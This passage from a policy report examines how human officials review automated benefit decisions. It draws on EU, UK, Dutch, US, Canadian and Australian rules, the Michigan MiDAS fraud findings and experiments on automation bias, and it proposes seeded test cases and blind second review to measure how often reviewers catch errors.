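EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that organisations could avoid the ICO's guidance, which covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, by having a person press a button while the software makes all the decisions that matter. The ICO's current draft answers this objection in principle because it does not accept a button press as involvement, but someone still has to discover that the official only pressed the button. A claimant cannot see this from a refusal letter. In May 2026 the ICO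 (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Competence

A reviewer needs to understand both the decision and the software. An experienced caseworker can tell whether a claimant meets the conditions for a benefit, but if she doesn't know that the software handles irregular wages poorly, she has no reason to look at them more closely.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have competence and training, and Article 14 expects them to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. The American memorandum also requires staff to have enough training to interpret the output and manage its risks. In Canada, the training requirement increases by level. Staff need documentation on the system at level II, must complete training courses at level III, and must repeat them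 at level IV, where the department also has to verify that they did.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm. If not, she has no independent view to compare with its answer. The authority also suggests asking whether reviewers know how often the algorithm is wrong and which inputs affect its result most. Where no one person can master both the subject and the technology, as may happen in medicine, a team can share the review. The authority cites an Austrian case in which a court required the organisation to train and instruct its assessors not to adopt the algorithm's results uncritically.

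The type of software affects how much technical knowledge a reviewer needs. The Dutch authority thinks organisations can generally arrange meaningful review of rule-based programs, because an official can follow the steps. With machine learning, where a computer works out the link between inputs and results, even an expert may be unable to explain why one claimant scored higher than another.

### Information

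According to the European guidelines, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, which may be more than the software used. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives two examples of why this matters. An algorithm may treat an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when someone put a comma in the wrong place, and it may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. If reviewers have no room to judge whether such circumstances matter, the authority says, the decision could still count as solely automated.

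This standard is demanding for a busy office because the reviewer will sometimes have to contact the claimant. The Dutch authority is cautious about such contact because data protection law limits what an agency may collect, and a request for more information can be unpleasant to receive. It recommends training reviewers to know when an enquiry is worthwhile and what else they could do.

Giving reviewers more information does not always help, because an algorithm may use thousands of data points, far too many for anyone to read. The order also matters, since people tend to rely on what they see first. If a file opens with the label "potential fraudster", or with a risk score in red, the reviewer may interpret everything after it accordingly. The authority therefore recommends presenting information neutrally and explaining what a figure means. A caseworker can learn very little from a risk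 score of 0.5 unless she knows what went into it and how other people score.

The AI Act is less helpful on information about the case, because Article 14 concerns what the system can do, where it fails and how to interpret its output. An agency could meet these requirements and still give the caseworker no access to the payslip that shows the mistake. The GDPR guidelines cover case information for decisions about individuals, so an agency using high-risk AI has to read the two laws together.

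### Time, staffing and waiting periods

None of these rules specifies how long a review should take. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens comes closest. It says that an intervention is less meaningful the less time the assessor has, but that no ideal length of time exists because the right amount depends on the context. It suggests that organisations ask how many assessments reviewers complete each day, whether there is a daily minimum, and how the time available compares with the seriousness of the decision. It also recommends testing the process before launch to find out how long a review takes.

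Those details come from the March 2025 consultation draft. The authority published the final version in July, and its announcement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), again warns that time pressure can affect the outcome. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* says the final version "requires" manageable workloads, which overstates its force, because the authority presents the document as practical help. An agency that ignored it would not break a separate rule about workload, but would find it harder to argue that its reviews were meaningful.

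The UK regulator's draft is no more precise. Leiu's summary of it lists a requirement that review happen every time and while the outcome can still change, but no minimum duration. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final guidance was due that summer, but it had not appeared by November. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027 at the earliest. The regulator is keeping the previous version of the guidance available until the new one is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

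The AI Act almost explicitly leaves staffing to the agency. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for the people who oversee a system, but lets the organisation decide how to arrange its own resources for that purpose. The Act sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The other rules in the table set no ratio of reviewers to cases, though German tax law requires a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases to go to officials, and the EDPS says organisations should check reviewers' workload.

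Waiting periods get a little more attention, mostly for reviews that the affected person requests. Under the GDPR, as in the UK, an organisation has one month to respond, or three at most. The American memorandum provides for "timely" human review, where appropriate, for people affected by high-impact AI, but does not define "timely". None of the five sets a deadline for review before a decision takes effect. Other laws may set a time limit for deciding a claim, but this covers the total time rather than the time a file spends waiting for a reviewer.

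Under the Dutch advice on risk selection, nothing significant may happen to a selected person while they wait for an official, though the advice does not limit how long they wait. An agency could apply the same idea, a safe hold, to a proposed cut in benefits by continuing to pay them until someone has reviewed the cut. A safe hold does much less for a person making a new claim, who has no income from the agency to protect.

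Because the law sets no minimum, a change in workload can affect the legal status of decisions without anyone noticing. The invented agency's caseworkers have 180 hours a week for review, and each case takes 12 minutes. If referrals doubled to 1,600 a week, they would have less than seven minutes for each. They might still read the files and sometimes disagree with the software. But at some point, which no regulator has specified, they would only be confirming its answers. A court could then treat the decisions as solely automated, even though the procedure, screens and job titles had stayed the same.

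### Australian reviewers who cannot change the result

Australia's aged-care assessors lack the authority that real review requires, because they have to accept the Integrated Assessment Tool's result. They collect the information about an older person's needs themselves, so they often know more about the case than any official reading a file. Many are also well placed to judge whether a level of funding is clinically sensible.

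Under the European guidelines or the ICO's draft, the assessors would not be meaningfully involved in the result, because they cannot change it, even though their knowledge affects what goes into the tool. The arrangement could still be legal in Europe, where a law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, but the government could not cite the assessors as one of those safeguards.

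The argument for a binding result is that it makes decisions consistent. Two people with the same needs should receive the same support, whoever visits them, and letting assessors freely override the tool might bring back the differences it was meant to remove. This is a serious argument. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that human assessors have biases and that avoiding those biases can be a reason to use an algorithm. People also sometimes distrust an algorithm that is known to be more accurate than they are.

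Critics reply that people who give the same answers on a form may have different needs. The tool can treat them consistently and still be wrong about one of them. Consistency does not require a complete ban on overrides. An agency could ask for written reasons, have a second assessor approve each change, and compare how often different offices override the tool. These checks would take time, but they would reveal arbitrary assessors and recurring faults in the tool.

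The Ombudsman's recommendation to let assessors override mistaken results is close to the critics' view. The government instead plans a review route for exceptional cases, so a routine mistake in an unexceptional case may not qualify. If officials on that route can change the result, they will have the authority that assessors lack, but only after the tool has decided.

Plans under the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for Australians with disabilities, raise a similar problem. Staff reportedly can send back a calculated budget but not change it. The agency defends this by saying that trained staff approve every plan. This has an advantage over spot checks because a person sees every plan before it takes effect, and the training addresses competence. If sending a plan back also suspends it, the approval counts as a review step, though a weak one.

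The protection this gives depends on what happens to a plan after staff send it back. A new assessment can correct a wrong fact, such as a missed diagnosis. If the facts are right but the formula handles them badly, the second calculation will produce the same budget as the first. The official who approves it may understand the problem but be unable to fix it. Read literally, Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision might be met, since an official approves the plan. The approval would not meet the ICO's test, which depends on whether the official could have changed the plan.

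From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act have to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs for decisions with significant effects on people. This may help a claimant discover that software set her budget, but it does not entitle her to a review by an official who can change it.

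## How well reviewers catch errors, and how to find out

An official can have the authority, training, information and time that the law requires and still approve a wrong decision. An agency can only learn how often this happens by testing its own reviewers. Research done elsewhere gives some idea of what to expect, though results differ widely between tasks.

### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

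A reviewer with automation bias accepts the software's output without enough checking. Her catch rate is low because she approves wrong actions that she would have corrected after a proper check. Her false correction rate is also low, because she changes very little. Unwarranted distrust is the opposite tendency, to reject correct output. It raises the false correction rate and may also raise the catch rate, because a reviewer who changes many decisions will change some of the wrong ones by chance.

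Neither the catch rate nor the false correction rate means much alone. If the invented agency's caseworkers tossed a coin for each of the 800 referred decisions, they would, on average, catch 70 of the 140 errors and turn 330 right decisions into wrong ones. The wider the gap between the two rates, the better reviewers are at telling wrong decisions from right ones. Reviewers with a 60% catch rate and a 3% false correction rate can do this fairly well, but reviewers with rates of 60% and 55% hardly can.

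A low catch rate may reflect automation bias, but reviewers may also lack a document they need, such as a payslip, or misunderstand the rule. To test for automation bias, an agency can give the same cases to two groups of reviewers and show only one group the software's answer. If only the group without the answer finds the errors, the answer probably misled the other group. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes periodic tests of how operators decide without the system.

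### Experiments with professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, which included such a comparison group. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained software to predict people's results from details such as age, education and income. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while a "fair" version used neither.

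In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no software, a third saw the fair system's grades, and a third saw the generic system's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the two systems equally often, although the researchers had told them which one they were using and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

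The advice still affected their choices. Professionals working without software favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. People can evidently distrust software too much and still adopt its biases. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

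The experiment doesn't yield a catch rate that a benefits agency could use, because participants chose between two strangers, with a few euros at stake and no file to check for contrary evidence. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were good, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Both complaints would apply in many benefits offices.

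Another hiring experiment found much heavier reliance on AI. According to HRD's trade press article *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was severely biased, they selected its preferred candidates roughly 90% of the time. The candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in a single pair of résumés showed that the recommendation was wrong, and the bias was visible only across many choices. This may explain the contrast with the European result. A caseworker who reviews one file at a time would have the same difficulty detecting that software treats one group of claimants worse than another.

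People also choose which advice to follow. In Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen's *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Gaudeul and colleagues cite similar findings on public-sector decisions. In one pair of experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and showed no automation bias. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

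Officials who rely on their own judgement can correct faulty advice if that judgement is sound. They are much less likely to question a wrong recommendation that confirms what they already believed. An agency should therefore worry most about errors that fit its staff's assumptions about claimants.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment fraud scandal provides figures from real cases, although they are harder to interpret because the cases were not assigned at random. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. The program decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later re-examined 62,784 unappealed fraud findings and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

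| Who made the fraud finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

(Many accounts give the program's error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the state's review, which covered 22,427 cases, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.)

Findings that an investigator had handled were wrong about half as often, but 44% is still a very high error rate. The published figures are also consistent with very different catch rates, because they leave out every case in which an investigator cleared the claimant. Suppose that investigators never cleared anyone who had committed fraud. If 85% of the cases that the program sent them were wrong, they must have stopped 86% of the wrong accusations to bring the share down to 44%. If only half of the cases were wrong, they needed to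 stop just 21%.

The reasons for the reversals are more informative. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged the person's wages over a whole quarter. For example, a woman might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job and claim benefits. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed.

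The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. Until then, even a careful investigator who looked at the same quarterly total and accepted the same method would have confirmed the error. To find it, she needed a weekly breakdown from the employer, which the agency said was often difficult to get. In another 15% of the reversals, staff learned something new by contacting the claimant.

According to the agency's final report, people in most of the reversed cases had not intended fraud but had received money they were not entitled to, so some still owed money after a reversal. The agency reviewed its own work and left out 4,955 cases that appeals had already resolved. University of Michigan STPP (2024), a programme on science and public policy, reports that the people affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

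### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Better evidence on the effect of review comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where people, not software, drafted the decisions. The Board rules on disputed claims for US veterans' benefits, mostly for disability. For nearly 15 years it randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions for review by full-time staff attorneys. An attorney who found a legal error wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

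In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases from a system that selected draft decisions for review at random. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts differed only by chance. If review had worked, fewer of the reviewed decisions would have failed on appeal, but the study found no appreciable effect on either appeals or reversals.

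Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) describes the attorneys as an elite group, so they did not lack competence. The more likely cause is how the Board counted errors. It told Congress and the public that 91 to 95% of its decisions were accurate, and such performance measures affected its funding. Yet when the reviewers passed a decision as error-free and the veteran appealed further, the case came back to the Board nearly three-quarters of the time. Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors.

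Reviewers passed 94% of drafts, by the Board's own figure, so they sent memoranda about only 6%. Even if every memorandum had prevented a reversal, review could have prevented at most six reversals per hundred drafts.

Veterans are more likely to appeal doubtful decisions, so this does not show that three-quarters of the approved decisions were wrong. Legal errors in a long opinion are also harder to recognise than a month's wages counted twice. But reviewers in a benefits office would have the same reason to let doubtful cases pass if their managers needed a high accuracy figure. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later reported that the Board was still checking a random sample of drafts each month and also monitored further appeals, but had not fully assessed what caused its common errors.

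### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have observed it mainly in visual tasks, such as searching X-ray images of luggage. There are good reasons to expect it in reviews of benefit files too, but its size there is uncertain.

The same clue is weaker evidence of a wrong decision when errors are rare. Suppose an odd payment date appears in 70% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. The table shows how likely a decision with an odd date is to be wrong.

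| Share of all reviewed decisions that are wrong | Chance that one with an odd date is wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 64% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 1% | 7% |

A caseworker who telephones the employer only when an error is more likely than not will call if 20% of decisions are wrong. If only 5% or 1% are wrong, she will approve the same case and miss errors she would have caught at 20%, even though she is just as able and conscientious. At 1%, about 14 of every 15 such calls would find nothing wrong.

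How often reviewers see errors also matters, because after weeks of approving correct decisions they may easily stop looking. Each of the invented agency's 30 caseworkers sees four or five wrong decisions a week. If only 1% of the 800 decisions referred each week were wrong, each caseworker would see one about every four weeks and, at a 60% catch rate, notice one about every six weeks. The EDPS checklist suggests rotating operators between tasks so that they do not fall into habits.

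Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors when the software improves. Suppose an agency finds that its reviewers catch 60% of errors when 17.5% of the decisions referred to them are wrong, and a software update then reduces the share of wrong decisions to 5%. The agency should measure the catch rate again, because it may no longer be 60%.

### Designs that may help

There is less evidence for particular remedies than for the problem itself. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban reported that some research supports asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the software's answer. But this would not have helped Michigan's investigators if they had averaged the wages themselves.

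Judging first also takes longer. If it raised review time from 12 minutes to 20, the invented agency's 800 cases would need 267 hours a week, but its caseworkers have only 180. In those hours, they could judge first in 150 cases and review the other 650 in the usual way. The 150 should be cases where a wrong decision would do serious harm.

If an agency requires reviewers to give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, each reason should include a fact that the reviewer could know only from the file, such as the amount on the May payslip. If "I agree with the assessment" is enough, they will soon paste it into every case. Even a specific reason proves only that the reviewer opened a document, and it takes time to write.

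Training should cover the software's known failures. The EDPS checklist recommends exercises based on real failure cases and a review of the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. A Michigan investigator who had worked through a few examples of averaged wages would have known when to ask for weekly figures. Such training can't prepare reviewers for undiscovered faults. The checklist also gives no evidence of how much each recommendation raises the catch rate.

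The experiments give little support to explanations as a remedy. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. The Joint Research Centre's participants could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but they still followed good advice only slightly more often than chance.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate cannot show how accurate reviewers are, because it depends on three quantities at once:

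override rate = (share of reviewed actions that are wrong × catch rate) + (share that are right × false correction rate)

Very different offices can therefore report the same rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed decisions that are wrong | 5% | 20% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| False correction rate | 1% | 0% |
| Override rate | about 4% | 4% |
| Decisions still wrong after review | about 3% | 16% |

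A manager comparing override rates would see no difference between the offices, although people who deal with Office B are more than five times as likely to end up with a wrong decision.

Changes in the rate over time are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 4% to 2%, the software may have improved, or caseworkers may have stopped reading the files. They may also have become afraid to disagree, like the Polish employment advisers who expected to have to explain every correction. A high rate is also worth investigating because, according to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has a deficient design and should not go into production until someone has dealt with the risks.

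The override rate becomes useful once tests have supplied the other two rates, because the agency can then work backwards to the share of reviewed actions that are wrong:

share wrong = (override rate − false correction rate) ÷ (catch rate − false correction rate)

The invented agency's caseworkers override 13% of decisions. If they catch 60% of wrong decisions and mistakenly override 3% of correct ones, the share of decisions that are wrong is (13 − 3) ÷ (60 − 3), or about 17.5%, which is about 140 of the 800. This estimate depends on how accurately the test measured those two rates. If the true catch rate were 50%, the same override rate would imply about 170 wrong decisions.

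### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer, placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch the error. Suppose the invented agency wants to know whether caseworkers notice wages that the software has counted twice. A small team outside the review unit takes a closed case and replaces the claimant's details with invented ones. It enters one month's wages twice in the income record, leaves the correct payslip in the file, and has the software propose to stop the payment. The case then joins a caseworker's queue like any other. If she approves the stop, the team records a miss, and a technical block prevents the payment system from acting on her approval.

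The team also has to seed correct decisions, including some that look odd, such as a large but genuine back payment. Without them, it cannot measure how often caseworkers change decisions that were right, and caseworkers would soon learn that every strange file is a test. The seeded errors should cover the known causes of error in realistic proportions. The agency should report the catch rate for serious errors separately, because caseworkers can catch most errors overall and still miss many wrongly stopped benefits.

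If caseworkers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but chance affects any sample. The 95% interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests, runs from about 50% to 69%. For the invented agency, that means correcting between 70 and 97 errors a week. The interval would be 41% to 77% with 15 catches out of 25, and 55% to 65% with 240 out of 400. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many seeded errors.

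Measuring how often caseworkers make false corrections takes even larger samples. If they wrongly change 3 of 100 correct decisions seeded as tests, the interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 8.5%. With 660 correct decisions going to review each week, caseworkers could be introducing from 7 to 56 errors a week. An agency that refers mostly correct decisions should therefore seed more correct cases than wrong ones.

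These intervals assume that the results are independent. If a few caseworkers handle most of the seeded cases, or many of the cases contain the same mistake, the real uncertainty is greater. There are also too few results per person to rank individual caseworkers. A hundred seeded errors among 30 caseworkers is about three each, and someone who catches all three may still have a true catch rate below 50%.

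Testing reviewers with seeded cases takes little of their time. If the agency seeds 100 wrong and 100 right decisions over ten weeks, the caseworkers review 20 extra cases a week, which takes four of their 180 weekly hours. Preparing believable files probably takes longer than reviewing them.

### Blind second review

Seeded cases contain only the errors the test team thought of. In 2014 a Michigan team might well have seeded cases with averaged wages and marked the fraud finding as the right answer. Blind second review can find errors nobody anticipated, because it uses real cases. A second official decides a case that a colleague has already reviewed, without seeing the software's answer or the colleague's. If the two disagree, a senior official or a small panel decides the case.

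The sample must include approvals as well as overrides, because every missed error is an approval. Each week the invented agency's caseworkers approve 696 decisions and override 104. Suppose second reviewers and the panel examine 100 of each and find that 8 approvals and 19 overrides were wrong. Scaling these results up to the week's cases gives about 56 missed errors and about 84 corrected ones, so the catch rate is 84 ÷ 140, or 60%. Caseworkers also turned about 20 of 660 right decisions into wrong ones, a false correction rate of 3%.

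This estimate is less precise than the one from 100 seeded errors because it is based on only eight missed errors. Even if the figures for overrides were exact, the 95% interval for the catch rate would be about 45% to 75%. Where errors are rare, second reviewers may have to read hundreds of approvals to find a handful of missed errors.

If two officials each decide 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 18% of cases even though each is wrong on only 10%. Someone therefore has to settle the disagreements. For the same reason, the second reviewer needs more time than the first, and preferably better sources. Including someone from outside the office, such as a former tribunal member, makes it less likely that both reviewers make the same mistake.

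The EDPS checklist recommends, as a safeguard, that more than one person independently review every decision with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. It also recommends recording how often operators disagree. Reviewing a random sample this way is enough to measure how well reviewers catch errors, but the agency must correct any error that the sample reveals.

Appeals are a cheaper outside check, but people choose which decisions to appeal and often bring new evidence. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions that came before them. The agency noted that hearings often produced facts it had lacked. So a successful appeal may show that an official missed something in the file, or that the file was incomplete.

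### Unhurried review and normal load

An agency that knows what share of errors its reviewers catch still has to find out why they miss the others. It can compare how they perform in good conditions and on an ordinary day. The test team randomly divides 200 seeded errors into two equal groups. Caseworkers review one group in protected sessions, with no calls and no time limit, and the other in their usual queue.

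Suppose caseworkers catch 75 of 100 errors in the protected sessions and 60 of 100 in the queue. The difference suggests that ordinary working conditions account for 15 of the 40 errors missed in the queue. Caseworkers miss the other 25 even with time to spare, so more staff would not help with those. The agency should look for missing records, misunderstood rules, and reviewers who trust the software too much.

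The comparison needs many cases, since the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 2 to 28 points. The sessions should also happen in an ordinary month rather than a quiet one, because results from a quiet month are weak evidence of how caseworkers perform when the queue is full. Caseworkers in a protected session will probably guess that someone is testing them and take extra care, so the 75% is closer to the best they can do than to what a slightly lighter workload would achieve.

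### Ethical and practical limits of seeding

A seeded case must never affect a real person. The EDPS checklist allows deliberate anomalies only if they neither harm operators' performance nor affect individuals. An agency therefore cannot let a real decision it knows to be wrong pass through the queue to see who notices. It also needs a reliable technical block to stop test files from reaching the payment system or producing letters, since either could cause harm. Altering real files also raises data protection questions, so invented claimants are safer, although caseworkers may recognise them as tests more easily.

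Seeding the caseload with invented claimants measures how well reviewers read a file, but it is a poor measure of how well they investigate. Invented claimants have no telephone or employer, so a caseworker who rightly rings to check will either discover the test or get nowhere. This weakness matters in systems like Michigan's, where staff often needed facts from outside the file. Someone on the test team can play the employer, but only for a small number of cases.

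Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. If 8 of the 800 referred decisions are wrong each week and the team adds 10 more, errors become more than twice as common, and caseworkers have more reason to look for them. The measured catch rate will then be too high. Spreading the seeded errors over many months reduces the distortion but delays the result. An agency might accept some distortion because occasional test errors may also keep reviewers alert, which is their stated purpose in the EDPS checklist.

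Reviewers should know that the agency uses seeded cases, but not which ones they are. Someone would eventually discover secret tests, and that would damage trust. Managers should use the results to improve the process, not to discipline people for single misses. A caseworker who fears for her job may start to override anything doubtful. She would catch more errors, but she would also harm claimants by overriding correct decisions. Because seeded cases describe invented people, the agency also has to remove them from its override statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the software.

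## Reviewing alongside other duties

On paper, the invented agency has allowed for its reviewers' other duties. Its 800 weekly reviews take 12 minutes each, or 160 hours in total. That is about 5.3 hours for each of the 30 caseworkers, who have each set aside six. Whether the plan works depends on what work the 12 minutes cover and whether caseworkers can keep the six hours free in an ordinary week.

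### Where the time goes

Suppose the agency times its reviews and finds these averages:

| Part of the review | Minutes per case |
|---|---|
| Reading the claimant's file | 5 |
| Working out why the software reached its result | 2 |
| Contacting the claimant or an employer (10 minutes, in one case out of five) | 2 |
| Recording the decision and the reasons | 2 |
| Getting back into review after another task | 1 |

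Reading takes longest because the caseworker needs the original documents, not just the software's summary. She then has to work out how the software reached its result, for example which months and employers it counted when it calculated that the claimant was over the income limit. A screen that listed those inputs would save her some of this work.

Contact with people outside the office is the least predictable part of a review. Four out of five cases need none, but when a call goes unanswered, the file stays open and the caseworker has to reread part of it when the person calls back.

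Recording can take up much of an official's week. Community Care's *Eileen Munro on the legacy of her child protection review* cites a survey in which children's social workers estimated that they spent 59% of their working time on case-related paperwork. That figure covers all their records, not only reasons for decisions, but it still gives agencies reason to be cautious about adding another compulsory text box to each review.

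The last item in the table is easy to forget. A caseworker who comes back from an interview about housing costs has to reopen the file, find her place and recall the rule. Even at a modest one minute per case, this adds up to more than 13 hours a week across 800 cases.

An average also hides large differences between cases. The EDPS points out that an official needs much less time to confirm that a picture shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a traffic offence. In a benefits office, a caseworker may need three minutes to spot that a month's wages were counted twice, but half an hour to decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. If more of the cases require judgement, an average of 12 minutes is no longer enough, even if the total number of cases stays the same.

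An agency cannot get these figures from computer logs alone, because logs record how long a document was open but not how long the caseworker thought about it. In *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*, based on long fieldwork among frontline welfare staff, Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025) observe that little is known about how officials get from the information they receive to the assessments they make. The agency would do better to sit with a few caseworkers and time complete reviews, including the calls.

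### When other duties take the time back

The plan leaves 20 spare hours a week, or 40 minutes per caseworker. If four of the 30 are ill or on leave, the others have 156 hours between them, four fewer than the plan requires.

If interviews and phone calls take back 1.5 of the six hours each caseworker had set aside for reviews, 135 hours remain, 25 fewer than the reviews need. The caseworkers can either cut each review from 12 minutes to about 10, or keep to 12 minutes and finish only 675 reviews a week, in which case the backlog grows by 125 cases each week.

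Cutting the average review from 12 minutes to 10 could remove an entire part of it, because caseworkers will not shorten every part equally. They must record a decision to close a case, but telephone calls are optional. If they stopped making calls altogether, the average review would take 10 minutes and all 800 would fit into 133 hours.

When Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined its fraud findings, 15% of the reversals in one group of cases came from information staff got by contacting the claimant. If the same share of the invented agency's corrections depends on a call, caseworkers who never call will correct about 71 errors a week instead of 84, and their catch rate will fall from 60% to 51%. Michigan's cases differed in many ways, so the 15% is only a plausible guess. The loss would be larger in an office where more errors can be found only by calling.

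Caseworkers who keep to 12 minutes per case and finish only 675 cases also correct about 71 errors that week. But the errors among the 125 waiting cases can still be corrected, and under a safe hold they do no harm in the meantime. A manager can see the waiting cases in a weekly report, but no report shows the phone calls that reviewers skipped. An agency that watches only its queue will therefore prefer hurried reviews, even though they do more lasting damage.

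### How frontline staff cope

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of this behaviour in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Teachers, police officers and welfare workers face more demand than they can meet, and their instructions often conflict. They cope by developing routines, rationing their attention and favouring cases in which they expect to succeed. Lipsky's main point was that these habits become the policy the public experiences, whatever the written policy is.

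Musil's *Managing dilemas* describes a tradition of research that explains social workers' treatment of clients as an attempt to avoid the dilemmas their working conditions create. He adds that these ways of coping can become part of an organisation's culture. A shortcut may therefore outlast the shortage that produced it, because caseworkers who join during the shortage learn from their colleagues that, for example, a ten-minute review is normal.

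The invented agency is 25 hours short each week, or 50 minutes per caseworker. Caseworkers can absorb a shortfall this small in several ways without telling anyone.

| Response | Who bears the cost | What the agency's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter checks | Claimants whose errors go unnoticed | Less time per review, if anyone logs it |
| Agreement by default | The same claimants | Perhaps a lower override rate |
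| Postponed casework | People waiting for other services | Longer delays elsewhere |
| Unpaid hours | Caseworkers | Nothing |
| Easy cases first | Claimants with complicated files | A normal number of reviews, but some very old cases |

The best documented response is to shorten the checks, as in Poland's job centres, described below. A more extreme response is to agree by default, so that the caseworker may still open the file but changes the result only if an error is too obvious to miss. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper by Cummings on decision support, mainly in aviation, for the claim that time pressure can make automation bias worse.

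Postponing other work protects the reviews but shifts the harm to people who depend on that work. Those who are never offered help are unlikely to complain that a caseworker was busy checking automated actions. Polish labour offices show a similar pattern, though review in particular was not the cause. According to the OECD's *Capacity assessment of the public employment services*, persistent shortages of frontline staff and growing administrative burdens have limited these offices' ability to reach new groups of clients.

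Unpaid hours are the hardest response to study because nobody records them. A reviewer can work an extra fifty minutes a week by missing one lunch break or staying ten minutes late each day. The arrangement depends on goodwill, and it distorts the agency's planning because managers see 800 complete reviews and conclude that 135 hours are enough for them.

Caseworkers can keep up their review counts without cheating by picking easy cases. Someone with 20 minutes before an interview will sensibly choose a case she can finish. If all 30 caseworkers do this, the claimant with three employers and a disputed address waits longest, and files like hers are probably the ones that most need human review. The agency can prevent this fairly easily by assigning cases instead of letting caseworkers choose.

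### Complacency under several tasks

A mixed workload can make reviewers complacent as well as short of time. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, links complacency to handling several tasks at once. Complacency here means monitoring an automatic system too little and so missing its failures. In typical experiments, participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. They miss more of that system's failures than people who only have to watch the gauges.

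People reasonably pay less attention to the automatic task because it seems to be going well, while the manual tasks need a response. The review reports that complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it.

A caseworker in a benefits office can finish a call before opening a file, whereas a pilot has to steer and monitor at the same time. The laboratory effect is therefore a doubtful guide to the size of the problem in benefits offices. But the competition for attention is similar. A claimant on the telephone needs an answer now, and so does a team leader who wants a report by noon, while the caseworker can accept the software's recommendation with a click. A caseworker who has learned that the software is usually right will give its recommendations whatever attention is left over.

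If this is correct, an agency could give reviewers as much total time as the reviews require and still get a poor catch rate, because that time comes in fragments between more urgent tasks.

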